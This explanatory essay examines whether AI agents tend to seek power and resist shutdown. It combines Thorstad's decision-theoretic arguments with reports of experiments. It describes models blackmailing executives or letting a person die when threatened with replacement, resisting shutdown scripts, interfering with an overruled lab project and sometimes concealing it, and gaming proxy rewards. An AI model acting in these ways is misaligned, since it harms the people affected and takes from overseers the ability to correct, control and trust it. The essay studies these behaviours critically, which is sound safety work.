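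A constraint differs from a heavy opposing reason because it isn't weighed against the gain. Suppose the makers of the report-writing agent give it a rule never to take computing power without permission, and the rule keeps such acts out of the comparison altogether, much as Raz's exclusionary reasons do. The agent will then refuse the power whether it would add 0.07 or 0.50 to the chance of success. If the makers instead give the agent an aversion as heavy as a 0.10 gain, it will refuse the power when the gain is 0.07 but take it when the gain is 0.50. So an observer who has seen the agent turn down only small gains can't tell whether it has the rule or the aversion.

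Few acts are certain to comply with a rule. A program the agent starts for a legitimate purpose might, very occasionally, end up running on a machine the agent has no permission to use. An agent that refused to take any such risk could hardly do anything, so a workable constraint must tolerate some probability of a breach. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad also argues that technical proposals for getting agents to accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" by making the agents considerably worse at their work.

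Finally, a reason might permit an agent to seek power without requiring it to. Suppose the improved chance of delivering the report has a justifying weight of 0.07 and no requiring weight, while the operator's wish that the agent leave the machines alone has 0.05 of each. The agent may take the power, since 0.07 is more than 0.05, but it may also leave it, since the improved chance has no requiring weight. Such a reason would never oblige the agent to seek power, but the agent still might. To rule that out, the operator's wish would need more than 0.07 of requiring weight. Reasons that permit without requiring don't arise for an agent that maximises expected utility.

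### Underweighting and swamping

Thorstad describes two forms of misalignment, both concerning how an agent weighs outcomes, that would be severe enough to make it seek power at humanity's expense. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent assigns significantly less disvalue to some types of human disempowerment than is desirable. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of that goal would outweigh the disvalue of human disempowerment.

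The numbers below are illustrative. They assume that the agent could take control of the world without any risk of failure.

| Agent | Disvalue it assigns to people losing control | Value it assigns to what it would gain | What it ought to do, by its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As its makers intended | 1,000 | 5 | Leave people in control |
| Catastrophic underweighting | 2 | 5 | Take control |
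| Rapid swamping | 1,000 | 4,000 | Take control |

The underweighting agent has an ordinary goal but gives too little weight to the reasons against taking control. The swamping agent cares about people exactly as much as it should, but it has an open-ended goal, such as digits of pi valued at 1 each, and control would bring it 4,000 more digits. Underweighting isn't enough by itself to make an agent take control. An agent that put the disvalue of taking control at 500 would be badly wrong, but it would still leave people in control if it stood to gain only 5.

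The two agents would also behave differently beforehand. One that gives people's control too little weight might well override them for small gains, and testers could notice. The swamping agent would respect people's control whenever it had little to gain, because a weight of 1,000 far exceeds a gain of 5 or 50. Its makers could prevent the problem by capping the value it assigns to its goal, but a cap wouldn't fix the underweighting agent.

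Training might produce either because developers often reward a system for a proxy, something that usually goes along with what they want. Thorstad mentions a system that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in every living person so that it can run more trials. A goal that led to good behaviour in training might also lead to bad behaviour in new surroundings. An agent trained to open chests with keys was placed where keys were plentiful, and it went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. A system with bad goals might also have reason to hide them.

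Thorstad accepts that some such errors will occur and escape notice, but he denies that anyone has shown they will be large enough to produce underweighting or swamping. The examples involve very simple systems, and he expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, answered no and gave the right moral reasons.

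His test shows that a model can recognise a consideration, but not how much weight the consideration has when the model is acting and has something to lose. Later experiments came closer to examining that.

### Threats of replacement and conflicting goals

The experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as agents that can send emails or run programs. The best known is *Agentic misalignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. It tested 16 models from several developers. Each managed a fictional company's email and had an opportunity to blackmail an executive or leak confidential plans to a competitor.

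Anthropic varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. In some runs the company was about to replace the model that day, and in others emails made clear that it would not. In some runs the model's assigned goal, such as serving American interests, clashed with a new company strategy, and in others there was no clash. The table gives blackmail rates for runs with both the threat and the conflict.

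| Blackmail rate | Models |
|---|---|
| 95–96% | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 79–87% | Claude Sonnet 3.6, Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| 51–67% | GPT-4.5 Preview, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 3 |
| 9–15% | GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5, Qwen3-235B |
| 0% | Llama 4 Maverick |

No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat nor a conflict, but either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in at least some models. Because the researchers changed these considerations themselves, this is good evidence that both affected what the models did.

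The runs with a threat of replacement but no goal conflict are the most interesting for the convergence thesis. In these runs, the replacement was a better model with the same priorities, and the researchers had given the existing model no particular goal. On an instrumental account, the existing model has little reason to stay, since its successor would do the company's work at least as well. If it resorts to blackmail, either survival matters to it for some other reason or something besides its goals explains the behaviour.

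Anthropic also designed the scenarios so that the harmful act seemed to be the only way for the model to achieve its goals. For example, emails implied that colleagues had tried and failed to change the executive's mind. In Sharadin's terms, the blackmail rates concern a reason to blackmail *rather than* fail. Anthropic says that the models preferred ethical ways of achieving their goals when they had any, so the same reason seems to have been much too weak to favour blackmail over an honest request. Claude Opus 4's 96% rate would be a poor guide to what it would do with more options.

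The rates measure how often each model resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4's rate was 96% and Claude Opus 3's was 51%, but this doesn't show that the reason to survive weighed nearly twice as much for Opus 4. Opus 4 might have had a stronger reason to protect itself or a weaker objection to blackmail, or it might have been quicker to see that blackmail was possible. The rates also depend on the prompt's wording. A small addition raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0% to 12%.

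As a competing consideration, the researchers also added explicit commands to the instructions, such as not to jeopardise human safety and not to use people's personal affairs as leverage. According to VentureBeat, harmful behaviour became less common but didn't stop. So the commands seem to have had some weight, though not always enough to prevent it. VentureBeat also reports that in a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic calls more artificial, some models let a person die rather than face shutdown in up to 94% of runs.

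Anthropic reports that the models acknowledged ethical constraints in their written reasoning and went ahead regardless. This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's sensible answer, because a model that can state the moral objection to an act may still perform it. It doesn't show that models underweight moral reasons on the scale he had in mind, since blackmailing an executive when few other options remain is far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

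A sceptic might say that the models were playing a part. The scenario gave them a character's name, a dramatic deadline and a compromising secret they could use, and a system that has learned from a great deal of fiction might continue the story as a novelist would. The behaviour would then be evidence about the story and very little evidence about what the model has reason to do. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had only been performing for people it knew were testing it. But this doesn't rule out role-play, because a character in a story would also state that the events were real. Claude also chose what to state, so the runs in which it called the situation real may have differed in other ways.

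### Instructions to allow shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research used a simpler setting, with no secrets and nobody to harm. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

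Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The researchers then gradually strengthened the competing consideration. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3 but only to 72% in Grok 4. When it added that they should comply even if this interfered with their current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. When it stated that the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's resistance fell to 2%.

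The sequence looks like a test of how strong an instruction must be to outweigh a model's reasons for resisting shutdown. A plain instruction was enough for GPT-5, while Grok 4 needed a much stronger one. But the stronger instructions were also clearer, so Grok 4 may have been unsure which of two orders took priority. If so, nothing outweighed the instruction to allow shutdown, and the model was mistaken about what its instructions required.

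Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* supports the second explanation. The researchers examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's setting and concluded that it resisted shutdown because it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the prompt made explicit that complying with shutdown came first, the model no longer resisted.

Thorstad reports two further results from this team, on three leading models. Resistance disappeared completely when the prompt explained how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. It also disappeared when the prompt gave the reason for the shutdown, namely that the developers were going to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. If these models had a weighty reason to survive, news of their permanent deletion should have made them resist more. (The explanation also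 made the request clearer and gave it a purpose, which may have increased its weight by more than the threat increased the weight on the other side.)

This contrasts with Anthropic's study, in which a threat of replacement made the models behave worse. In Google DeepMind's version, the prompt explained and requested the shutdown, whereas in Anthropic's scenarios the models learned of their replacement from other people's emails. A model that mainly follows instructions could well respond differently to the two situations.

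Commenters on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* disagreed about what it had shown. One thought that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation, and that the model sees that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals but doesn't find this compelling enough to override an explicit instruction to the contrary. The commenter said researchers should measure how strong such reasoning is, particularly as developers train models on longer tasks, and that this would be more informative than asking whether anything can stop a model from following it.

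The commenter describes a reason that exists but is outweighed. Another participant replied that the results fit a narrower explanation, in which a model told to do a task may resist shutdown because it would prevent that task, without any general tendency to preserve itself. This narrower reason comes from the user's instructions, so the user can remove it as well as outweigh it. If the model's underlying aim is to do as it is told, and it has been told that shutdown comes first, then finishing the maths no longer serves that aim once the script is due to run. The model would comply whether the instruction outweighed the reason or removed it, so the rate of resistance would be 0%.

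Thorstad gives other grounds for caution. The experiment was a single study of a single task, and none of the models could have caused significant harm in it. Most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, so the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He still concludes that developers should give shutdown requests clearly and explain them.

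### Newer models

Results from 2026 are better on the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up to Anthropic's study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the blackmail scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about a way of prompting models to reason through ethical questions, includes a small replication of the blackmail and espionage scenarios, in which the rate of harmful actions was 0% in all 16 combinations tested.

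That replication is weak evidence. It describes only three runs of the blackmail scenario on each reasoning model, and a model that blackmails one time in three would show no blackmail in three runs about 30% of the time. Some replies under the new prompting method also ran out of space before the model stated its decision, and the paper counts these as harmless. The paper could not test its prediction that the method would reduce harmful behaviour, because there was none to begin with.

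A fall in the blackmail rate also does not show by itself which weights have changed. Training might have given people's interests more weight in a model's choices, but it might equally have taught the model only to avoid blackmail, or to recognise a scenario that had by then become famous. Only new scenarios could distinguish these explanations, and Lynch and colleagues built several.

In one scenario, a fictional AI laboratory plans to alter a model. The agent working on the project objects because the altered model could no longer withdraw its consent, but the project leader has considered the objection and overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference, in which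 the agent overstepped its authority but told the team, was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 13 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, GPT-5.5 in 7, Claude Opus 4.8 in 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.

Here a concern for another model's welfare competed with the instructions, and neither the agent's own survival nor its resources were at stake. So an agent's other final goals don't always favour leaving people in charge. But most of the models that interfered were open about it, which suggests that honesty had more weight for them than obedience, at least in this setting.

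Lynch and colleagues urge caution about the frequencies. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version in which it would fail. Twenty runs are also too few to rank models. By the method they use for their error bars, even a model that never interfered in 20 runs could have a true rate of about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more than any other model. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion made little visible difference, though so few runs could easily hide a real one. Lynch and colleagues are also cautious about the models' written reasoning, because it may not reflect what produced the behaviour. A model can write down one consideration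 and act because of another, as the finance minister could with her sugar tax.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to help him hide a payment to himself from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him but refused to fabricate the board's approval. In another, it refused to send a misleading notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors despite his orders. An AI system plays the founder and can vary each conversation, so GPT-5.5 faced slightly different considerations each time. A frequency for the whole scenario averages over these differences, so two models with the same frequency may have responded to different reasons.
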